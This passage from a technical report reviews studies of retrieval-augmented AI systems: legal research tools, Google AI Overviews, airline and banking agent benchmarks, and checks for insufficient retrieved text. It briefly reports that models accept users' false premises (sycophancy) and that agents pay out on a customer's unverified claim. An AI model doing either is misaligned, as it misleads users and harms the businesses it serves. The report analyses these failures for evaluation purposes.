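Here *m*<sub>1</sub> is the share of errors that the filter misses, *m*<sub>2|1</sub> is the share of those that the model also fails to stop, and so on. Developers usually know different rates, because they or their suppliers test each component separately on a full range of cases. In a live system, the filter and the model have already removed the easy cases before an error reaches the answer check.

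Suppose that 100 of the 200 unanswerable questions retrieve text on a plainly different subject and the other 100 retrieve near misses. Each stage stops most of the errors it can in the first group, but few in the second. The average rates are the same as before.

| Stage | Stops, different subject | Stops, near miss | Average | Errors left if we multiply averages | Errors actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
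| Relevance filter | 50% | 10% | 30% | 140 | 140 |
| Model abstains | 90% | 30% | 60% | 56 | 68 |
| Answer check | 85% | 15% | 50% | 28 | 54 |
| Reader opens the citation | 45% | 5% | 25% | 21 | 51 |

The user receives 51 wrong answers instead of 21, and almost all of them come from near misses. The answer check would stop half the errors in a test on all 200 cases, but in the live system it stops only about 20% of the errors that reach it. In the worst case, every error that got past the model would also get past the other three stages, and 80 would reach the user.

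Some of this overlap is likely in practice, because Amiraz and colleagues found that rerankers favor distracting passages and that different language models tend to be misled by the same ones. An answer check that uses another language model may therefore accept an answer based on a similar but off-topic passage. Its errors might overlap less if it worked differently, for example by comparing the product number in the question with the one in the document's record.

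A developer can measure how often errors actually reach the user by running unanswerable questions through the whole pipeline and counting the wrong answers. Testing each stage only on the errors that earlier stages missed would also work.

### The Seekr test on Treasury statements

Financial statements are a good place to look for near misses because they contain thousands of nearly identical numbers (*Beyond Top-K*, 2026).

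Seekr, an American AI company, tested how two models handle off-topic retrieved text, using 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements under three conditions. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports the results.

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
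| Whatever a search of all the statements returned (accuracy on answered questions only) | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The second row shows that finding the right document does not guarantee the right answer. With 80 questions, the drops are a net loss of eight correct answers for Llama and four for Qwen. Qwen's loss could be chance, because even if only four answers changed, all four would go the same way by chance one time in eight. Llama's drop is harder to attribute to chance, but the extra statements also made the prompt longer, and the three conditions don't separate the effect of length from that of similarity.

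The third row shows a much larger drop in accuracy. According to the study, most of it came from the search selecting the wrong record. Between six and seven of every ten answers were wrong. The models did not stop these errors by abstaining, since the percentages cover only the questions they answered. For the same reason, the row isn't directly comparable with the other two, and a system that declined most questions could have the same accuracy as one that declined none.

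Seekr also tracked which source shaped each answer and concluded that models sometimes draw on another record even when they have the right one. It correctly argues that a right-or-wrong score cannot reveal this, but it has a commercial interest in the argument. Seekr's *AI & LLM Reference* describes its business as "explainable" AI and lists a product for testing and certifying models. The paper's author, Ben Faircloth, leads a team that supports enterprise sales, according to his Seekr staff biography. The accuracy figures are plausible given the other evidence on distractors, but both models date from 2024, and Seekr does not claim that the rates apply to other models or uses.

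A separate university study found that AI made a similar kind of error when reading company filings. According to a report by Thomson Reuters, the main problem was misusing figures the company had disclosed, rather than inventing them. The AI often picked the wrong figure, misread its scale or confused one line item with another. It made fewer mistakes when the information came in XBRL, a format that labels each figure in a company's accounts for software to read.

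### Commercial legal research tools

The legal study shows how many errors can reach users despite a finished product's safeguards. LexisNexis had said that its tool, Lexis+ AI, passed every prompt through at least five checkpoints, and it promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

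The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions after seeing which ones caused errors. Eighty were general legal research questions, 70 depended on a particular court or time, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded every answer by hand. On a sample of 48 answers, a second grader gave the same final label 85.4% of the time.

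False and misgrounded answers counted as hallucinated, while refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | About 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | About 44% |
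| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | About 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but for different reasons. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by its publisher's lawyers, so it often found nothing suitable and gave an incomplete answer. Almost half of its complete answers were wrong or wrongly sourced. A tool can therefore have a low hallucination rate simply because it answers only a small share of questions. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a document search.

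Magesh and colleagues then compared the hallucinated answers with the lists of retrieved documents to find what caused each hallucination. A hallucination could have more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval: the search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority: wrong court, place or statute, or an overruled case | 38% | 23% | 34% |
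| Reasoning error: the model misread or misapplied the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy: the model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor retrieval contributed to a hallucination on a similar share of all questions for each tool, at about 8% for Lexis+ AI (0.47 × 17%), 7% for Westlaw and 6% for Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw's search looks much better in the figures above because they are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers, and Westlaw hallucinated more often. Its extra hallucinations came mainly from reasoning errors, which affected about 20% of its answers, compared with 5% and 8% for the other two. The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not the exact text the model received, so the causes they assigned are informed judgments.

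Several of the errors involve sources that shared words with the question but were about something else. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, it turned to a case about deadlines in tax court. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge. The plaintiff's name was William Luther and the short court order used the word "judge" nine times, which probably explains the match.

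The Wilgarten answer also shows that a working link doesn't prove an answer is correct. The case exists and the citation links to it, so LexisNexis could call the citation hallucination-free in a narrow sense. A reader would have to open the case and look for the judge's name to find the error.

Magesh and colleagues use a stricter standard of groundedness than most computer scientists, because they require the source to be the law that applies. An answer that accurately repeats a decision from the wrong jurisdiction therefore fails their test.

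The researchers made the questions difficult on purpose, so the rates don't show how often lawyers meet these errors in daily work. The rates also describe products from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test.

Newer models make some of the same kinds of error when they search the web. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* tested models including Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, and found that retrieval failures were the most common cause of error, at 38.8%. The second most common cause was a source on the right topic with plausible details that did not correctly answer the question.

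### Google's AI Overviews

A Gemini model writes Google's AI Overviews, the summaries with links to web pages that appear above the ordinary search results. Oumi, an AI company, tested them for *The New York Times* by searching Google for the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, the set of factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used. Search Engine Land reported that the Overviews were 85% accurate with Gemini 2 and 91% accurate after Google moved to Gemini 3.

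Over the same period, the links became a less reliable way to check the answers. In October 2025, the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026). In February 2026 the figure was 56%. Combining these figures with the accuracy rates gives the following shares of all answers:

| | October 2025, Gemini 2 | February 2026, Gemini 3 |
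|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported by the links | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

AI Overviews gave fewer wrong answers, but readers could also confirm fewer of the correct ones from the links. Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, asked how someone can know that a true answer is true.

Some of the unsupported answers may have come from the model's memory, but the test doesn't measure how many. An answer also counts as unsupported if the links confirm only part of it, or if the model used a page that the overview didn't link to. Memory alone probably doesn't explain the overall accuracy, because Gemini 3 hallucinated 28% of the time without search in Google's internal tests, according to TechSpot. Those tests may have used different questions, however.

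Google disputes the analysis. In July 2026, a spokesperson told The Deep View (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026) that the analysis used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark known for errors, and did not reflect what people search for. The grader was HallOumi, Oumi's own model. Google can also produce different overviews for the same search seconds apart, which adds noise.

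These are fair reasons to doubt the exact rates, and especially estimates of the total number of wrong answers on Google, which assume that ordinary searches resemble SimpleQA. They don't explain the rise from 37% to 56% as well, because both rounds used the same benchmark, including any errors in it. The grader might still have treated the two models' styles of answer differently. The Decoder also points out that the study did not test whether people would have found better answers through ordinary search results.

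The February figures are also becoming dated, since Google had launched Gemini 3.5 by July. AI Overviews remain part of Google Search, and Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews technology for families, found no setting that lets children and teenagers search without them.

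## What changes when the model is given a complete policy text?

Legal research tools and Google's AI Overviews generate answers from whatever a search finds. A company whose rules fit in a prompt can instead give the model their complete text, an arrangement called the policy-text setting. This removes the risk of retrieving the wrong passage, but the model can still misapply the rules.

### Three ways to supply the rules

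A developer can put the whole policy in the prompt, select the right documents in advance, or have the system search for rules chunk by chunk.

The airline and retail tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, give the agent the whole policy. An agent is a model that can call software tools, for example to change a booking. In the airline tasks, a simulated customer makes a request, and the agent must talk to the customer, follow the airline's policy and call the right tools (Princeton, *Benchmark* page). The agent doesn't have to look for the rules, because τ-bench largely provides the tools and procedures at the start (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026, *τ-Knowledge*).

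τ-Knowledge extends τ-bench with tasks in which the agent has to find the rules itself. Shi and colleagues also ran the same tasks with the needed documents supplied, and again with every document in the prompt, so the results allow a direct comparison of the three arrangements. The documents average 279 tokens, about the size of a chunk, which makes the search results similar to those of an ordinary RAG pipeline.

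### What a missing rule means

A model given a complete policy can treat the absence of a rule as evidence that the rule doesn't exist. If an airline's full list of baggage fees has no fee for musical instruments, the airline has no such fee. When the model has only five chunks of that list and none contains the fee, it may be in a chunk that the search missed.

Suppose a rule on the customer's question exists with probability *p*, and the search finds an existing rule with probability *r*. If the results don't contain the rule, the probability that it exists anyway is

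$$P(\text{rule exists}\mid\text{not found})=\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)}$$

With *p* at 50%, this gives:

| Chance that the search finds an existing rule | Chance that the rule exists although the search didn't find it |
|---|---|
| 28% | 42% |
| 57% | 30% |
| 100% | 0% |

In τ-Knowledge, GPT-5.2 without reasoning found an average of 28% of the documents it needed, and Claude Opus 4.5 found 57%. Both agents used the same embedding model and could search repeatedly. At these rates, a failed search is only weak evidence that no rule exists. The last row applies when the model has the complete policy and notices every rule in it.

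The heater shop could give its model the full warranty for heater A instead of one chunk:

> This warranty applies only to heater A.
> The warranty runs for 24 months from the date of purchase.
> For heaters used in a business, it runs for 6 months.
> The warranty on a replacement heater runs for the rest of the original period or for 3 months, whichever is longer.

Like a restored heading, the first line shows that the 24 months don't apply to heater B. But the model can't conclude that heater B has no warranty, because the text is complete only for heater A, and the model can't tell from it whether another document covers heater B. To rule out a warranty, the model would need a list of every warranty the shop offers, and the developer would have to tell it that the list is complete.

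Developers also have to decide what the model should do when it finds no rule. Under the τ-Knowledge prompt, agents must not make up policies or actions, and must tell the customer if they can't find relevant information. This is sensible, but in a search-based system, a failed search can lead the agent to withhold something the rules allow.

In one τ-Knowledge task, a customer wants to close a credit card because of its annual fee. According to an internal document, agents should offer a one-year fee waiver to anyone who has been a customer for at least two years, but the customer doesn't know about it. An agent that misses the document may close the card without offering the waiver, and nothing in its reply would look wrong.

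### Errors with every rule in the prompt

The full heater A warranty leaves room for three common kinds of error:

- **Missing an exception.** A café owner asks about a heater in the café, and the model answers "24 months" instead of 6.
- **Combining clauses wrongly.** A customer receives a replacement heater after 23 months. One month of the original period remains, so the 3-month minimum applies, but the model gives the replacement a new 24-month warranty.
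- **Stretching a rule.** The model tells the customer with heater B that the warranty lasts 24 months, despite the first line.

In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make mistakes when one reply has to satisfy several rules. Their test, COPAL, uses 30 invented companies with an average of 29 rules each. Each chatbot had its company's complete rules in the prompt and no search tool. The researchers used language models to generate 900 customer requests, nearly all involving two or three rules. Each request came with a list of what the reply had to include and avoid.

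In one example, a chatbot is allowed to describe products but not to give personal medical advice. If a customer asks about a product and their own health, the chatbot should describe the product without giving medical advice. A full answer would break the second rule, and a refusal would withhold information that the first allows.

For five models, the researchers also split each request into versions that involved only one rule. The models handled 2.42% to 4.15% of the single-rule versions wrongly, compared with 15.89% to 49.33% of the combined requests.

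If a model had a 4.15% chance of error on each of three rules, and the errors were independent, it would fail 1 − 0.9585³, or about 12%, of the combined requests. Even the best model failed more often than that, so separate mistakes on each rule don't fully account for the failures. Request length doesn't explain the gap either, since error rates were similar for the shortest and longest quarters of the combined requests (29.25% and 30.65%).

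Across nine models, the average error rate on combined requests was 33.1%. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate and DeepSeek-V3.2 the highest:

| What the reply must do | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the permitted part and omit the rest | 13.2% | 46.4% |
| Meet a condition first, such as an identity check | 17.9% | 49.7% |
| Reveal some details and withhold others | 13.1% | 50.9% |
| Hand the request over to another channel | 22.0% | 53.3% |

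Seven of the nine models did worst on requests where a condition had to be met before the chatbot could share certain information. Models often gave that information before checking the condition. When a chatbot made an error, it usually either gave everything it should but also something it shouldn't, or avoided the prohibited content but left out something useful.

Liu and colleagues designed the requests to expose mistakes, so the 33.1% is not an estimate of errors in ordinary use. Two test models failed 31.94% of the requests written with COPAL's full method, which chooses combinations and targets likely mistakes, but only 4.03% of those a model wrote directly from the rules without that method.

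The researchers also labelled 1,000 real conversations with deployed chatbots, which better reflect ordinary use. In 47.6% of them, the customer's request involved more than one rule, and errors were about three times as common in these conversations as in those involving one rule.

The automatic grader probably missed many errors. In a sample of 200 replies, it caught 69.6% of the errors people found, and it wrongly flagged 4.7% of the good replies. If those rates held for the whole test, the true error rate on combined requests would be about 44%, compared with the measured 33.1% ((33.1 − 4.7) ÷ (69.6 − 4.7) ≈ 0.44).

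When the same grader received the company's full policy instead of the list for each request, it caught only 26.1% of the errors. A model that checks replies against a complete policy has to work out which rules apply and how they fit together, which is the task the chatbot failed.

### City chatbots

Liu and colleagues also tested three chatbots that American cities offer to the public. They used public policy documents to write 30 requests for each chatbot and graded the responses with the same automatic grader.

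| Chatbot | Replies judged wrong |
|---|---|
| Tampa, ASK TAMI | 13 of 30 |
| Denver, Sunny | 15 of 30 |
| Seabrook, Ask Sunny | 16 of 30 |
| Total | 44 of 90 (48.9%) |

The requests were again deliberately difficult, so residents probably receive wrong replies less often than in this test. The differences between the cities could easily be due to chance. Some of the chatbots' instructions may also differ from the public documents, so the grader could have marked a reply wrong even though it followed the city's rules.

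The results show that COPAL's method can find errors in both real and invented products. They don't show what caused the errors, because the researchers graded only the replies. A chatbot with all the city's rules in its prompt and one that retrieved the wrong page could give the same wrong reply.

### τ-Knowledge

τ-Knowledge uses 698 documents, totaling 194,562 tokens, from an invented bank called Rho-Bank. They cover products such as savings accounts as well as internal procedures. Language models generated the documents from a structured database, and people revised them while writing the 97 tasks. A task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average. Many tools appear only in the documents, so an agent must retrieve the right document to discover them.

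An agent passes a task only if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state. For each task, two reviewers confirmed that the needed documents were enough to solve it.

Some tasks include the kind of nearly relevant document that misleads ordinary RAG systems. In one, a business owner wants a recommendation for one checking account and one savings account. Three accounts of each type meet the owner's requirements, so the right choice depends on the bank's current promotions. The documents include four promotion notices, but the October promotions ended two days before the conversation and favor different accounts. An agent that relies on an October notice, which is a genuine bank document, will open the wrong accounts.

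Shi and colleagues had some agents search with BM25 or an embedding model, which returned ten documents per search. Others received the documents as files and explored them with text commands. All agents could search without limit. The figures below are the average share of tasks each model passed in a single attempt.

| Model | Needed documents supplied | Best search method | All 698 documents in the prompt |
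|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 32.7% | 25.5% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 24.7% | Too long for the model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.8% | 22.4% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3% | 20.6% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 15.7% | 11.1% |

The best pass rate was 25.52% with search and 39.69% with the needed documents supplied. Without any documents, the models in the same test passed only 0.8% to 2.3% of the tasks. They passed some partly because two of the 97 tasks test whether the agent avoids making something up when the information doesn't exist.

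Supplying the right documents raised Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate by 15 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 7. The best model still failed about 60% of the tasks, so most of the difficulty remained when the agent didn't have to search for the documents.

The agents could have made most of their individual decisions correctly and still had these low pass rates. If each task required 9.5 independent steps, an agent that got each step right 91% of the time would pass about 40% of the tasks. At 87% per step, it would pass about 26%. Answering a customer's simple question takes far fewer steps.

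The agents were also inconsistent. When given the needed documents, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 26.8% chance of passing a task on all four attempts. When agents had to search for the documents, the best result was 13.4%, from GPT-5.2 with an embedding model.

### Why the complete text did worst

The models did worst when the prompt contained every document, even though it included everything they needed. The full collection was about 37 times as long as the documents an average task required. The models likely did poorly in part because many similar rules drew their attention away from the ones they needed, as in the long-prompt experiments by Gao and colleagues.

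GPT-5.2 was also far less consistent in this arrangement than when it explored the documents as files. Its chance of passing a task was 11.86% in a single attempt and 2.23% in both of two attempts, so it repeated only about a fifth of its successes. When it explored the files, it repeated about two-thirds.

The collection is just under 200,000 tokens, the size up to which Anthropic said in 2024 that developers could put everything in the prompt. All three models that Shi and colleagues tested with the whole collection in the prompt passed fewer tasks than they did with search. Anthropic's advice may still work for simple questions, but a collection that fits in the prompt can be too large for a model to apply reliably.

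The absence of a rule from all 698 documents is strong evidence that the bank has no such rule, but only if the model can search the documents reliably. If it overlooks a rule in its prompt, it may conclude that the rule doesn't exist, as it may also do when retrieval fails to find the rule.

### How the agents failed

Shi and colleagues used language models to explain the failed attempts, then grouped the explanations. They highlight four types of failure, which together account for just under half of the failures.

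| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor searching and unsupported assumptions | About 23% | Asked which account has the highest referral bonus, the agent considers only credit cards |
| Mishandling products that affect one another | About 14.5% | The agent recommends a savings account with a bonus rate, though another account's basic rate is higher |
| Doing things in the wrong order | About 5% | The agent files a dispute before asking for a higher credit limit, and the open dispute blocks the increase |
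| Trusting the customer's account of the facts | About 4% | The customer claims that the bank has approved a dispute, and the agent pays without checking |

Only the failures in the top row depend mainly on search. An agent with every relevant rule in its prompt could still make the other mistakes, which together were about as common as those in the top row.

The referral-bonus example resembles the heater shop's problem. The customer didn't name an account type, and the agents found accurate text about one type and treated it as the whole answer. They could have asked which type the customer meant, or searched for text about the others.

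### Newer scores

Scores on the banking tasks have roughly doubled since March 2026. In Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an undated update from the company that develops the benchmark, GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of the tasks in a single attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. Sierra describes the second figure as more than double the 9.3% that GPT-5.2 reached at launch. But GPT-5.2 had reached 13.4% with a different search method, and compared with that score the improvement is closer to 50%.

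GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. Sierra attributes GPT-5.5's success to better queries and to searching again whenever the customer raised something new. The weakest agents searched once at the start and relied on whatever they found, as a basic RAG pipeline does.

In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard for the same set of tasks, listed these top scores:

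| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% |
| Grok 4.6 (High) | 50.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 50.5% |

These agents had to find the documents themselves, but they scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 did in March when it was given the documents it needed. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test, since Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a new version of the tasks in August and reported slightly higher scores across the evaluations it updated that month. The leaderboard may also lack some of the newest models, because Artificial Analysis has since replaced the banking tasks in its main index with another test.

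Models do much better on τ-bench's older tasks. Sierra reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google's models lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 82.1% on a cleaned-up set of the airline tasks. The choice of tasks greatly affects the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the original airline set and 71.8% on the cleaned-up one.

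Having the policy in the prompt does not explain the whole gap between the airline and banking scores. The March models passed at most 40% of the banking tasks even when given the right documents, so the banking tasks are also harder.

### Health policy in chunks

Maharjan and Yadav tested retrieval on policy documents from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model ten questions and scored each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 1. They report average scores of 0.347 without retrieval, 0.621 with the top three chunks from a vector search, and 0.797 with a reranker added.

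However, the ten published scores for the reranked version average 0.700. The answer relevance scores without the reranker average 0.797, so the paper probably swaps the two averages.

The smaller gain comes entirely from one question, about laws on reporting infectious diseases. The basic search found nothing useful for it and scored 0, while the reranked version scored 0.80. On the other nine questions, both versions averaged 0.69. Reranking raised three of those scores, lowered three and left three unchanged.

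The paper's abstract also mentions comparing two ways to split the documents, but the paper reports no separate results for them. It concludes that splitting breaks up multi-step policy procedures. This is plausible, since a chunk can contain a rule without its exception, but the experiment didn't measure it or include complete documents for comparison. The AGORA study, with 300 questions, is stronger evidence of how a model uses fragments of policy.

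### The Air Canada and Cursor cases

Articles on AI hallucination often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued.

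The chatbot's reply linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which stated that the policy did not apply to requests made after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two tickets and applied for the refund within the 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal disagreed, because a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada also noted that the correct rule was on the linked page. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

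So the correct link did not protect either side. Moffatt still bought the tickets, and the airline still had to pay.

The Air Canada case is weak evidence about RAG because nobody outside the company knows how the chatbot worked. The Civil Resolution Tribunal said that Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The error looks like a missed exception, but an employee could have written the same sentence in a script.

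In April 2025, a support bot that used a language model told a customer of Cursor, an AI code editor, that a subscription covered only one device. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, then wrote on Reddit that it had no such policy. He did not say in the post whether the bot had searched any documents. It may have retrieved an off-topic passage, or it may have invented the rule from its memory of other companies' licences.

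The fix depends on which explanation is right. If the bot had Cursor's complete subscription terms, it should have treated the absence of a device limit in them as evidence that there was none, but if it had only a few chunks, it should have replied that it couldn't find a rule.

### Checks and remedies for each arrangement

A developer can choose a suitable check by finding out whether the model had the rule it needed. More searching won't help if the model already had the rule, and better reasoning about the supplied text may not help if the rule was missing from it.

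| Arrangement | Cause of error | Typical error | Suitable check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole policy in the prompt | The model overlooks a rule or combines rules wrongly | A café owner hears "24 months" instead of 6 | Test requests that involve several rules, and list what each reply must include and avoid | State the policy's scope first, put exceptions beside their rules, and remove unrelated documents |
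| Right documents selected in advance | The selection omits a document, or the model misapplies one | The bank closes a card without offering the fee waiver | Compare the selection with a reviewed list of the documents the task needs, then test the replies | Link each rule to its exceptions and related procedures so that the system supplies them together |
| Rules found chunk by chunk | The search misses the rule or returns a near miss | The customer with heater B hears "24 months" | Ask questions that the store cannot answer, and compare the product, date and place in the question with those in the source | Keep headings with chunks, fetch the full document once a chunk matches, and let the model abstain |

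## Can a system tell before answering that the retrieved text is not enough?

A system that retrieves its rules in chunks needs to notice when the chunks don't contain the answer, ideally before the model writes one. Leaving this to the model works poorly, at least for smaller models. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters, with instructions to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions for which the text was insufficient.

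Developers can add a separate check before the model answers. The check that takes the least compute uses scores the retriever has already produced. Others call a second model or read the answering model's internal activity.

### Similarity and reranker cut-offs

The simplest check is a relevance filter with a minimum similarity score, which widely used toolkits such as LangChain and LlamaIndex support.

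A near miss can score higher than a useful chunk. Suppose the heater shop adds a data sheet for heater B that uses the product code HB-200 and the word "guarantee". The question's vector is still (3, 2, 0).

| Chunk in the store | Vector | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| "The warranty runs for 24 months." (heater A) | (3, 1, 0) | 0.96 |
| "Rinse the heater's filter once a month." | (1, 3, 0) | 0.79 |
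| "HB-200: guaranteed for one year." (heater B) | (2, 1, 2) | 0.74 |

A cut-off of 0.8 keeps only the wrong warranty, and a cut-off of 0.7 keeps all three chunks. No cut-off keeps the right warranty and removes the wrong one.

In *The Magnitude Mirage*, Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) used 11 retrievers and 28 collections to test whether the highest similarity score could distinguish searches that found a relevant document in the top 25 from searches that found none. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.58 and 0.75 on ordinary topic matching, depending on the retriever, and between 0.52 and 0.61 on questions that required logical reasoning. A high score mostly means that the topic matches, and a document on the right topic can still have the wrong date or fail some other condition in the question.

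They got better results from the gap between the highest score and the *k*-th highest:

$$\text{Gap}=s_1-s_k$$

Two searches can both have a top score of 0.85. In one, the 25th document scores 0.60, so the gap is 0.25 and the best match stands out. In the other, the 25th document scores 0.82, and the gap of 0.03 suggests that the search found many vaguely similar documents and no clear match.

Holdcroft and colleagues then had a Qwen model answer the reasoning questions and calculated what its accuracy would have been if it had answered only those with the highest scores or the largest gaps.

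| Share of questions answered | Accuracy, chosen by top score | Accuracy, chosen by gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.8% | 74.1% |
| 25% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 64.5% | 68.8% |
| 100% | 63.5% | 63.5% |

The top score was almost useless. The gap helped and takes no extra computation, but the system had to decline nine in ten questions to gain about 11 percentage points.

The gap might not help the heater shop. In the original three-chunk store, the wrong warranty scored 0.96 and the canteen's hours scored 0.13, so the wrong chunk stood out. The benchmark questions all had relevant documents in the collection, so the results don't show what happens when the store lacks the answer.

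*MAM-AI* (2026) comes closest to a recent test on natural queries. It tested the retriever of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, using clinical case descriptions from Kenya. A language model graded 6,228 retrieved chunks for relevance and rated about a fifth as containing complete, specific information.

| Minimum similarity | Chunks kept | Share of kept chunks with complete information | Share of all such chunks kept |
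|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70% | 26.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.55 | 36% | 34.5% | 62.7% |
| 0.60 | 11% | 41.3% | 23.5% |

Even the strictest cut-off kept more unhelpful chunks than good ones and discarded three-quarters of the good ones. The top chunk's margin over the rest did worse than the similarity score, with an AUROC of 0.57 against 0.72. This differs from what Holdcroft and colleagues found, perhaps because they rated whole searches and the medical test rated individual chunks. A developer can't assume the margin will work on a new collection.

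A cut-off on a reranker's score should catch more mismatches, but that score still measures relevance, and rerankers tend to favor distracting passages.

### Asking a language model whether the text is enough

Joren and colleagues turned their definition of sufficient context into a prompt for a language model, which they call an autorater. The rater receives the question, the retrieved text and the date of the question, but not the true answer. The prompt asks the rater to:

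1. List the smaller questions that would settle whether the text is sufficient, including any about hidden assumptions or arithmetic.
2. Answer each of them.
3. Write an explanation, then output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient.

In the prompt's one solved example, the question is when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The text names the British Railways Board as the publisher and gives its dates as 1963 to 2001, so the context is sufficient. For the heater question, a good rater would check which heater the 24-month warranty covers and find that the chunk doesn't specify one.

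Joren and colleagues compared several methods on their 115 hand-labelled cases. One was an entailment model, which judges whether a text logically supports a given statement. Another searched the text for the true answer. The error counts below follow from the published precision and recall figures.

| Method | Needs the true answer | Accuracy | Sufficient texts rejected | Insufficient texts accepted |
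|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the solved example | No | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | No | 87.8% | 4 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without the example | No | 87.0% | 8 | 7 |
| Entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 17 | 3 |
| Search for the answer string | Yes | 80.9% | 15 | 7 |

The best rater did better than both methods that had the true answer, entailment and string search. This is partly because entailment is a stricter test than sufficiency. If the reference answer concerns one person and the text describes another with the same name, the text can be sufficient without supporting the reference answer. String search fails for simpler reasons, such as a date written in a different format.

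The result is encouraging because many of these cases are near misses, but it rests on only 115 cases. The margin of error on 93% is about 5 points either way, and the lead over FLAMe comes from six cases. FLAMe reads long text in pieces of 1,600 tokens and accepts the whole text if any one piece is sufficient, so it can miss an answer that depends on facts in two pieces. This weakness may not be reflected in its score.

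A rater that already knows the answer may label the text sufficient without checking it carefully. To prevent this, *S2G-RAG* (2026) prompts the rater to reject the text if only the rater's own knowledge supplies the answer. The rater must also list what is missing, which in the heater shop example would be heater B's warranty period. A developer can show that list to the user or use it for another search.

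### Smaller and faster evaluators

Calling a large model before every answer is slow and expensive. Corrective RAG, a 2024 system, graded the retrieved passages with a much smaller evaluator of 770 million parameters. The evaluator graded each passage separately, so it could miss an answer spread across several, and it graded relevance more than sufficiency.

Chen and colleagues compared this evaluator with newer methods on pairs of texts, one sufficient to answer a question and one insufficient. For example, the question may be when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. The sufficient text has one passage that names the director as Bong Joon-ho and another that gives his year of birth. The insufficient text keeps the first passage but has one about the film's awards in place of the second, so both passages are about *Parasite* but neither gives the year of birth.

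Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a method gives the sufficient text the higher score. A tie counts as half, and random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

Detecting insufficient text is too easy in tests that pair questions with unrelated passages. On SQuAD 2.0, counting how many of the question's words appeared in the passage scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage, but only 0.573 when people had written them about the passage itself. A check that works on unrelated text may therefore be nearly useless when the text is on topic but lacks the answer.

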